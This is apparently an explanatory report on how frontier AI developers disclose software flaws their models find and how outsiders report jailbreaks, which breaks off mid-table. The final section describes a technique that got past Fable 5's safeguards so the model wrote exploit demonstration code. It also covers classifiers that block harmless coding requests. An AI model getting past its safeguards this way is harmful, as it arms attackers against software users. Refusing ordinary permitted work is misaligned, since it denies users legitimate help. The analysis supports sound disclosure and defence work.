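# Public participation in frontier AI vulnerability disclosure and access governance

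## What is disclosed, who gets access and who counts as the public

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security flaw in software, usually first the people who can fix it and later everyone who uses the software. Its customs developed when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of time. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now find flaws faster than people can fix them. Their developers have responded with restricted access, releasing a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users they have approved.

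Private companies decide when to disclose a flaw and which organisations may use the strongest models to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. Both decisions affect many people outside the companies. Organisations with early access can find and repair their own flaws, while everyone else waits to be notified. Here, public participation means any arrangement that gives outsiders information about these decisions, a chance to be heard, a seat on the body that makes them, or the power to make them.

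### A flaw from discovery to patch

Suppose a clinic's booking website relies on Formreader, a small, fictional open-source library that turns scanned forms into text. Formreader reserves memory for a 255-character file name but never checks whether the name it receives is longer. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the clinic's server run their commands. The missing check is a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not allow. A script that builds such a file and sends it is an exploit. Once an exploit circulates, people who could never have found the flaw themselves can use the script to attack.

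*Zero day attack*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. The clinic would have suffered one if an attacker had exploited the flaw in Formreader before its maintainer knew about it. People also use "zero-day" loosely for the vulnerability itself.

In this case a researcher working with an AI model finds the flaw first, and disclosure follows the orderly path described in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988. The researcher writes privately to the maintainer, who looks after Formreader unpaid in the evenings. The maintainer reproduces the fault, acknowledges the report and proposes a disclosure date. The maintainer then writes a patch, a single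 line that rejects any name over 255 characters. The researcher tests it, and the two exchange drafts of their public notices. On the agreed day, the maintainer releases the new version and both publish their notices.

The flaw also gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a single number for everyone to use. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, issue the numbers. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a record contains the number, a brief description and references, but leaves out the risk, the fix and the technical detail because the catalogue is meant to link other databases.

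A severity score comes separately. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, and a flaw at 9.0 or above is critical. Formreader's flaw would probably be rated critical, since a stranger can exploit it remotely and take over the machine. But NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that the score measures severity, not risk. The base score rates the flaw's innate features, so Formreader's score would be the same whether three or three thousand clinics used it.

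Until 15 April 2026, NIST added its own score to every record. NIST (2026) explained that its staff could not keep pace with submissions, which had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. They had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST now adds details only to records that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely adds a score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. A record for an obscure library like Formreader might well have to wait. NIST's backlog dates from early 2024, before the current models, so AI has added to an existing shortage.

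A software patch doesn't protect a clinic until someone there installs it. Until then, the clinic may be in more danger than before the patch was released, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

The orderly disclosure process is a compromise, and the disagreement behind it bears on nearly every dispute about AI and disclosure today. In the early years, researchers reported flaws to the software's vendor and kept quiet. CERT, as the centre was then known, checked reports, alerted vendors and published once a fix existed. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that vendors had no reason to hurry, because nothing was published before a fix. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers who had found them. This frustration led to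 full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything, often including demonstration code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Microsoft's security response manager, Scott Culp (2001), attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He was writing after a year of damaging worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. Code Red, Nimda and three others had all exploited flaws for which someone had published such instructions, and some had reused the published code down to the file names. The publicity also failed to get people to protect themselves. Patches had been available, in some cases for as much as a year, but few users had installed them. Culp argued that administrators don't need to know how an attack works to apply a fix.

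Schneier answered that the case for secrecy assumes the researcher who publishes a flaw is the first to find it, when attackers have sometimes known of it for months or years. He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time, which rises as more people learn of it, jumps when someone writes an exploit, and falls after the patch, though never to zero. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Supporters of secrecy wanted to shrink that area by limiting who knows about the flaw, while supporters of publication wanted to shrink it by forcing a quick repair.

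Culp and Schneier were partly talking about different stages, and each may have been right about one. Culp's best evidence concerns the period after a patch exists, when users are slow to install it and exploit code helps attackers. Schneier's concerns the period before, when a vendor under no pressure may never write a patch. Neither counted the attacks that publication had caused or prevented.

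Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline. By 2001 CERT was giving vendors 45 days before publishing. The older name was "responsible disclosure", which CERT/CC avoids because vendors and finders use the word "responsible" to accuse each other. The deadline puts pressure on vendors to fix the flaw. Schneier argued in *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007) that telling vendors privately first works only while full publication remains a credible threat, because insecure software hurts its users far more than its maker.

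The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication of the details. It is often 90 days, but each finder chooses its own. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the window open-ended by default for flaws the company finds in other people's software, while Anthropic is moving to 30 days for serious ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic is shortening the window because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, which strengthens Schneier's earlier premise. Anthropic would still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which reflects Culp's worry about publishing them.

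### Flaws in software, flaws in models, and incidents

People now use "AI vulnerability disclosure" for at least three different things. Suppose a criminal persuades a model to bypass its safeguards, has it search Formreader's code, and uses what it finds to steal the clinic's records. This example involves a flaw in the model, a flaw in ordinary software (Formreader), and an incident (the theft), and a different party has to deal with each.

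Disclosing software flaws is a familiar practice, but AI models now find some of the flaws. The maintainer can fix a flaw, and each organisation that runs the program must then install the fix. Publication endangers organisations that have not yet done so and the people who rely on them, such as a clinic and its patients. The AI developer whose model found the flaw can usually only report it and perhaps suggest a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers only flaws the company finds in other people's software. A separate policy covers outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own systems.

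A model flaw is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The AI developer takes the vendor's place, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can change the safeguards for all users at once. Nobody can do that for copies already downloaded. Publishing a flaw endangers the potential victims of misuse, who may never have used the model. It can also expose other developers, because some flaws affect many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems for AI flaws, found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know must write to each one.

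Sometimes it is unclear who could fix a vulnerability. CERT/CC once issued a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. The method's inventors could not repair deployed products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. CERT/CC concluded that the vendor-centred model of coordination may not suit some machine learning problems.

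Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, while CERT/CC's definition also includes attempts. A patch cannot undo an incident, but the clinic can contain the damage, the maintainer can close the hole and the AI developer can make a repeat less likely. Publication can hurt victims by revealing who they are or that their systems are still vulnerable, and it can embarrass the companies involved. The case for secrecy is weaker than for an unpatched flaw, since the attacker already knows what happened and other possible targets may not. A rule that suits one of these objects can be wrong for another. A 30-day deadline makes sense for Formreader's maintainer, but not much sense for a patient who wants to know whether a thief has their records.

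### Who the public is

"The public" is just as loose a term. Government agencies often speak in its name. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the CVE catalogue, NIST runs the database that adds details to it, and the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Agencies have legal powers and access to secrets that other outsiders lack. They also have their own interests, which for some governments include using unpatched flaws for espionage.

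Organised civil society means groups outside government and business, such as non-profits, research groups and open-source foundations. Some already hold responsibility. For example, FIRST, a US-based non-profit, owns and manages the scale used to score the severity of vulnerabilities. A non-profit may know a field well but represent only its members and funders.

Independent researchers and maintainers do much of the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and they take part because they have skills or code that the process needs. Their interests can conflict, because a researcher may want a finding published soon while a maintainer with many findings to address wants more time.

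Ordinary citizens, including the clinic's patients, bear much of the harm and can seldom patch anything themselves. CERT/CC's scheme includes them at the end, as readers of the public notice.

A process can include one of these groups and leave out the rest. To design their reporting system, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities, safety groups, incident databases and coordination bodies. This was a sensible choice for a technical form, but their list of participants has no category for ordinary users, so the exercise was not a consultation of the general public.

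Complaints about how insiders are chosen are also old. When some groups offered chosen members early notice of flaws, Bugtraq's moderator, Elias Levy (2001), asked what the qualifications were, and whether the list stopped at the hundred largest companies or the thousand largest. One such group charged $2,500 a year, which Levy thought any attacker with a post-office box and a website could pay. Levy also expected these groups to exclude open-source authors, because open-source updates reveal the flaw to everyone. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme which gives selected participants access to an AI model for cyber defence, raises the same question about qualifications.

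### Degrees of participation

How much say people have is a separate matter from who they are. The idea of ranking participation by power comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a former federal adviser's study of US anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. Arnstein called citizen participation "a categorical term for citizen power" and described a ladder with eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. Above them, in ascending order, are informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

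Four degrees are enough for disclosure and access:

- People are *informed* when they receive information and have no channel for an answer. A published advisory or disclosure policy does this.
- They are *consulted* when someone asks for their views and remains free to ignore them, as with a survey or a hearing.
- They are *seated* when they belong to the body that deliberates but cannot bind it. Arnstein's term was placation, and the typical case was a few hand-picked residents on a board whose majority could outvote them.
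- They are *deciding* when the outcome depends on their agreement, through a majority, a veto or a delegated power. This covers Arnstein's top three rungs.

The degree of participation depends on a committee's powers and procedures as well as on how many seats the public holds. In Philadelphia, a residents' council held only five of the eleven seats on the committee that planned a federal programme, but residents shared in the decision because no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. In New Haven, residents held eleven of twenty-one seats, but the city council had the final say. The CVE catalogue is a milder case from vulnerability disclosure. Its board, which includes companies, universities, government departments and users of vulnerability data, chose the present format of CVE numbers by a vote.

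Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. Disclosure adds a difficulty that urban renewal did not have, because telling everyone about an unpatched flaw can help an attacker. This is a reason to limit public involvement in handling individual flaws while they are unpatched. It is a much weaker reason to limit public involvement in setting general rules, such as how long a disclosure window should last or what qualifies an organisation for access.

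### Events of 2026

In February OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified defenders more permissive models in tiers. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April. On 15 April NIST stopped adding details to every CVE record. On 7 October Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic was widening vetted security teams' access, with fewer safeguards, to its most powerful models. On 16 November Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that, for reports made from 1 January 2027, the company would cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others. The same day, Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026) reported that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research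 team, would move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

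## How developers disclose software flaws found by their models

When an AI company's model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the company handles it under a policy that it wrote and can change on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published such a policy. Google's Project Zero predates today's models but has changed its rules because of them. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that negotiating with vendors over each one was becoming unmanageable.

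### Three policies compared

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's policy for flaws found by its Claude models both begin with a private report to the maintainer. They differ most on what happens if no fix appears.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has authorisation to test | Open-source and commercial software, including products OpenAI uses itself | Vendors' products and open-source projects |
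| Review | A human researcher has "generally" confirmed each finding | A security engineer reviews every report | Reports only flaws of substantial severity and demonstrated impact |
| Deadline | 90 days; for reports from January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | None | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Full technical details | 30 days after a patch (45 before January 2027) | No fixed time | At the deadline, patched or not |
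| Exceptions | 14 more days if a fix is under way; 7 days in total for a flaw under attack; other changes for unusually hard fixes | OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is unresponsive or the law requires it | Flaws under attack or already public; a vendor's request to publish; rare hardware cases |
| Who may hear early | An outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply; all affected parties if a flaw spans many projects | Coordination centres, CISA and similar bodies abroad | Everyone learns the vendor, product and deadline, but not the flaw |

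OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix. Maintainers who work on software in their spare time will probably welcome that. OpenAI can still publish a flaw when a vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence", so the threat of publication that Schneier thought essential remains. But because OpenAI decides when a vendor has reached that point, a slow vendor can't tell how long it has, and users have no date by which they can expect to hear about the flaw.

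Anthropic and Google both set disclosure dates but disagree about how a patch should affect them. Suppose Formreader's maintainer releases a patch for a critical flaw 20 days after the report. Under its 2027 rule, Anthropic would normally publish the full technical details around day 50, giving clinics a month to install the new version. Google's Project Zero would publish them on day 30 under its 2028 rule. Project Zero also used to wait 30 days after a patch, but Silvanovich dropped the wait because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates "a false sense of secrecy".

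That argument applies well to a skilled attacker with a good model, but less well to someone who only copies published exploits. Silvanovich concedes that the assumption of zero delay doesn't fully match how attackers behave. The disagreement depends on how many attackers still need the write-up, and neither Silvanovich nor Anthropic offers figures on this.

Anthropic gives maintainers longer deadlines for less serious flaws. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it, so Project Zero will use one deadline for everything it reports.

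All three organisations tell somebody about a flaw before the public learns the details. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has publicly named the vendor and product, and given the deadline, within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) announced this practice as a trial, and Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, joined it. A clinic can't patch anything with that information, but it can ask its supplier about the flaw.

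OpenAI reserves the right to inform coordination centres and government agencies without the vendor's consent, and even instead of the vendor. Its staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected product and, if so, involve the teams responsible. This is a sensible precaution, but it means OpenAI can protect itself while other users wait. Anthropic's policy has no clause on checking its own use of affected products. Companies that search for flaws with Anthropic's models under Project Glasswing had to keep their findings inside the programme until May 2026, when Anthropic let them share at their own discretion (Quartz, 2026).

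### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes running totals of what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. These figures are from its dashboard for 2 November 2026, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
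| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

More findings are waiting for outside review than for any other step. Six outside firms reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write the report, and Anthropic calls this human work the rate-limiting step. Roughly 28,000 candidates have had neither an outside review nor a direct report. It is hard to say how many are real, because a candidate is any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced. The 94.2% rate among reviewed candidates can't simply be applied to the rest, because Anthropic prioritises critical and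 high-severity flaws and the firms count duplicates as real.

A second backlog forms between confirmation and reporting. The firms have confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic has reported by this route. Some are duplicates or bugs others had already reported, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it lacks the capacity to report.

The third queue is the maintainers', with about 4,460 reported findings that have no known patch. Some reports were only days old when Anthropic took the count, and patches always lag behind reports, so the 12.4% patched so far understates the share that maintainers will eventually fix. More reviewers would lengthen this queue, because they would send maintainers confirmed flaws faster than maintainers are fixing the ones they have.

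Project Zero (2019) looked at 1,927 issues it had reported since February 2015 and found that vendors had fixed 1,629, or 85%, within 90 days, and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. This is decent evidence that a firm deadline works when reports arrive at a rate people can handle, but it doesn't show whether a 30-day deadline will work when they arrive by the dozen.

Anthropic sent 63% of its reports to maintainers without the outside check, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers asked for unsorted findings. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with a policy that a human researcher generally confirms each report, unless Anthropic's own staff checked most of them. Human review also affects the deadline, because Anthropic's new 30- and 45-day windows exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as the output of OSS Scanner, its free code-scanning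 service for open-source projects. Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow.

The outside firms' disagreements with Claude's severity ratings rarely affected the deadline. The firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88% of 1,868 findings, but upheld only 170 of the 302 it had rated critical. They moved most of the others down to high, which has the same 30-day deadline. Only 95 disagreements, about 5% of all findings, crossed the line between high and medium, where the deadline changes.

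### What the ledger can prove

Anthropic has to keep unpatched flaws secret, so it uses a ledger of hash commitments to let outsiders check later that it found the flaws it claims to have found.

A hash is a string of characters computed from a text by a public formula. The formula used here, SHA-3-512, turns a text of any length into 128 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, detailed text from its hash, or to write a second text with the same hash. Someone who publishes a hash has therefore committed to a text without revealing it.

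If Claude found the flaw in Formreader, Anthropic would write a file with the project's name, the location of the faulty code, a description, the steps to reproduce the fault, the severity ratings and a hash of the demonstration exploit. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the entry then goes through three stages:

1. Before the maintainer knows of the flaw, the ledger contains only the hash and a commitment date.
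2. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. Formreader's name stays hidden.
3. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug, and normally publishes the original file. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3-512 and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

If the strings match, the file is the one Anthropic committed to, so Anthropic can't have made the flaw sound worse or swapped in a better finding afterwards. If an outside firm later revises a severity rating, Anthropic shows the revision beside the original rating.

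The dates are harder to verify. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date may be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can prove a hash's age only as far back as the oldest saved copy of the ledger that includes it.

Outsiders also can't tell from the hashes what Anthropic left out. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, fewer than a fifth of the number of candidates, because Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report. If it decided to keep a flaw to itself, or to tell only a government, the ledger would look the same. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, and outsiders then see a crossed-out hash and never learn what it stood for. It may have an innocent reason, such as finding that the entry is a duplicate. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell because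 Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. It explained the drop openly, but outsiders have to take the explanation on trust.

### Missed deadlines and two clocks

Nearly three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity examined it in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step but also listed its shortcomings.

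The most serious complaint was about deadlines. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still secret, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Garrity said those 30 days would be the real test. Anthropic has since revealed many findings, but on 16 November it acknowledged that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports past the 90-day deadline. It did not say how many, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days, which had not run out by early December. Some of the most serious flaws have therefore stayed secret for more than 90 days, three times the 30-day limit Anthropic is about to adopt. The delay may well have been kind to maintainers and prudent for users, but it also means that in practice Anthropic could miss the 90-day deadline without saying so, and it could do the same with the 30-day one.

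Garrity also found the policy contradictory. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but elsewhere said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The numbers have changed since, but Anthropic has kept both statements. They are compatible if the first covers announcing that a flaw exists and the second covers explaining how to exploit it, but the policy doesn't make this distinction explicit. It also doesn't specify how much Anthropic will publish about a flaw that reaches its deadline without a patch.

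Anthropic has done better on record-keeping. Garrity was puzzled that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system and the only flaw with a CVE number that Anthropic mentioned when it announced Glasswing. He was also puzzled that the ledger showed CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had one. The November dashboard includes the FreeBSD bug and counts 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Garrity also asked for the component scores behind each severity rating, but that request seems to have had less effect, since Anthropic still gives severity as one of four words.

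The backlog has grown. When Garrity wrote, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate flaws and had reported 1,596 findings in about 60 days. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years. By November, the number of candidates had risen by about 14,900 and the number of reports by about 3,500. Garrity worried that other people would find the same flaws in the meantime, and there were already signs of this. Some entries had patches that predated Anthropic's report. For one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the security company AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic got in touch.

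### The maintainers' side

Maintainers had trouble with AI-generated reports before the developers' programmes began. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed the project's bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because worthless AI-written reports were taking up so much of its volunteers' time. Reports from the developers are much more likely to be genuine, but these also create work for maintainers, who have to act on real flaws and can't simply discard the reports.

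The work falls unevenly across software projects. Among the CVE records that Anthropic had published by 2 November, 13 were for the encryption library wolfSSL, and 12 each were for the office suite LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. Other programmes add to maintainers' work. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that in the first week of a collaboration with OpenAI, the firm's engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects. They filed 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues. Trail of Bits called the output of such models a "firehose" and said maintainers must separate real flaws from plausible mistakes.

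Developers have tried to make the reports easier to handle. Engineers on the OpenAI project review findings first and help to write patches. Anthropic includes a patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. It also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. These offers are useful, but somebody who knows the program still has to find the free time to check that a suggested patch doesn't break anything, and that time is scarce.

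Before shortening its deadlines, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports the most flaws to. Besides worrying about the publication of unfixed flaws, the vendors raised two concerns that Silvanovich took seriously. A short deadline could push vendors to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones that came without a deadline, and a vendor that knows it can't meet the deadline may stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in steps over more than a year, whereas Anthropic is going from 90 days to 30 in one step for its most serious findings. Both effects should most worry the projects with the least capacity, but Silvanovich's account mentions consulting only the vendors that Project Zero reports to most.

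A pair of flaws in PHP, an open-source language that runs websites, shows how much work a single fix can involve. The security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI used the experience to propose a process for critical flaws in widely used software:

- Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then set frontier models to look for ways around it.
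- Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies and makers of web firewalls, get early notice.
- The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included CISA, two White House bodies and partners abroad.
- Maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
- After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people to install it.

OpenAI would choose early recipients by their role in protecting others, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret, and would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. These criteria partly answer Levy's old question about who qualifies. Maintainers would have the final say, which gives a group outside the company power over the decision, but an unpaid maintainer would have to choose between hosting companies. Shared help may make this choice easier. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that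 about 20 organisations had set up Akrites, a joint response team for critical open-source projects.

The PHP response took about two months. Starting in January, Anthropic will normally allow half that time for a critical flaw, although its policy permits extensions for complex fixes. But Wiz had found the same flaws without OpenAI's help, so an attacker could have too. The case supports both those who want more time for repairs and those who think flaws no longer stay secret for long.

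### When no one can issue a patch

PHP had maintainers who could fix it, but on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about a weakness that no maintainer could have fixed. Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Large quantum computers, if built, could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so NIST has issued standards meant to withstand them. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

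If an attack like this became practical, even flawless implementations of ML-KEM would be vulnerable. Fixing the weakness would require a different standard, and replacing the old one in browsers, banks and phones would take years. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers software. Its closest provision is for flaws that require a change to a specification, where the company promises to work out a timetable with the vendor, but a mathematical problem has no vendor. Project Zero has faced a milder form of this difficulty with hardware, and made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

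Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers, rather than a vendor, on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They belonged to what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break. The members are researchers, mostly at universities, and serve in a personal capacity. The group went public on 29 November, when people online were already speculating that AI had broken encryption, according to Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

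The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the next day. Its main conclusion was that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best known attacks, which already need far more than anyone can perform. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

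The attack changes how fast the difficulty grows as the lattices get bigger. As a simplified comparison, suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of one building block of the lattice, and another takes n raised to the power of log₂ n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work of the first attack by 2²⁵⁶ but that of the second by only 2¹⁷. Anthropic's attack grows in the second way, with extra factors that make it impractical at the sizes people use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks, so the attack's better scaling in n doesn't directly weaken either standard.

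The group expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would extend to the actual standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new cryptography, since a much smaller quantum computer would break today's systems. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that schemes can be changed quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the work does not break lattice cryptography. NIST said on 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

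Publishing after two weeks was reasonable in this case because there was no patch to wait for, the attack was useless to criminals, and people planning a change that takes years benefit from early warning. However, Anthropic reported that it had found no better attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and the group could only relay this as Anthropic's statement. The group urged AI developers to publish what they had tried, which systems had held up, and how much effort they had spent on each. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a system resisted a long search or Anthropic barely examined it.

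Other discoveries remain secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Both had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

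These weaknesses can already be remedied by switching to the newer standards, which rely on different mathematics. Secrecy is easier to defend in this case because people can adopt the remedy without knowing how the attack works, as Culp argued about patches, and because they would need far longer than 30 days to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

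The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the weaknesses have been known or how serious they are. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the details and mentions no hash commitment that would let outsiders check the companies' account later. Outside cryptographers could test the reassurance about the lattice attack themselves, but for the unpublished weaknesses they must rely on statements from the two companies and the US government.

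## How outsiders report flaws in the models themselves

An AI company that receives a report about its own model has far more staff and money than Formreader's unpaid maintainer, but the flaw is harder to identify precisely and the company has more to lose from publicity.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to handle than a bug

Formreader fails the same way every time, and a one-line patch fixes it. A language model's output, however, is partly random, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The developer may need many attempts to learn how often it works.

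Repairs are also probabilistic, making an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. Much of the defence comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, and the US government's response led Anthropic to take it offline for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The real risk is smaller, because Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse and says the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. The Formreader patch,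 by contrast, protects a clinic that has installed it however many times an attacker tries.

The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A developer can nearly always stop more jailbreaks by refusing more legitimate work. Willison (2026) quoted an objection that the prompts in the Amazon case worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model that couldn't answer such requests would be worse at fixing bugs.

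Repairs are also unlikely to be final. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The time it takes to find the next jailbreak varies enormously, and the proof doesn't predict it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had undergone 1,700 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

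A jailbreak that works on four companies' models also needs four repairs, whereas PHP's maintainers could write one fix for everybody who used PHP.

People also disagree about whether a given jailbreak matters. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so someone who gets past them may reach only something harmless. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in this category, though the US government had treated it as a national security matter. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In a separate case that month, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker had announced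 a jailbreak of Fable 5 and Anthropic had denied that it was one.

### What each company accepts

Most reporting programmes cover the ordinary software around a model, such as login pages and databases, and exclude what the model itself can be made to do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both test models from outside the companies and have had reports ignored or disputed, so they know the system well but have a grievance against it. The table combines their account with Anthropic's own terms and the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

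| Channel | What it covers | Payment | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
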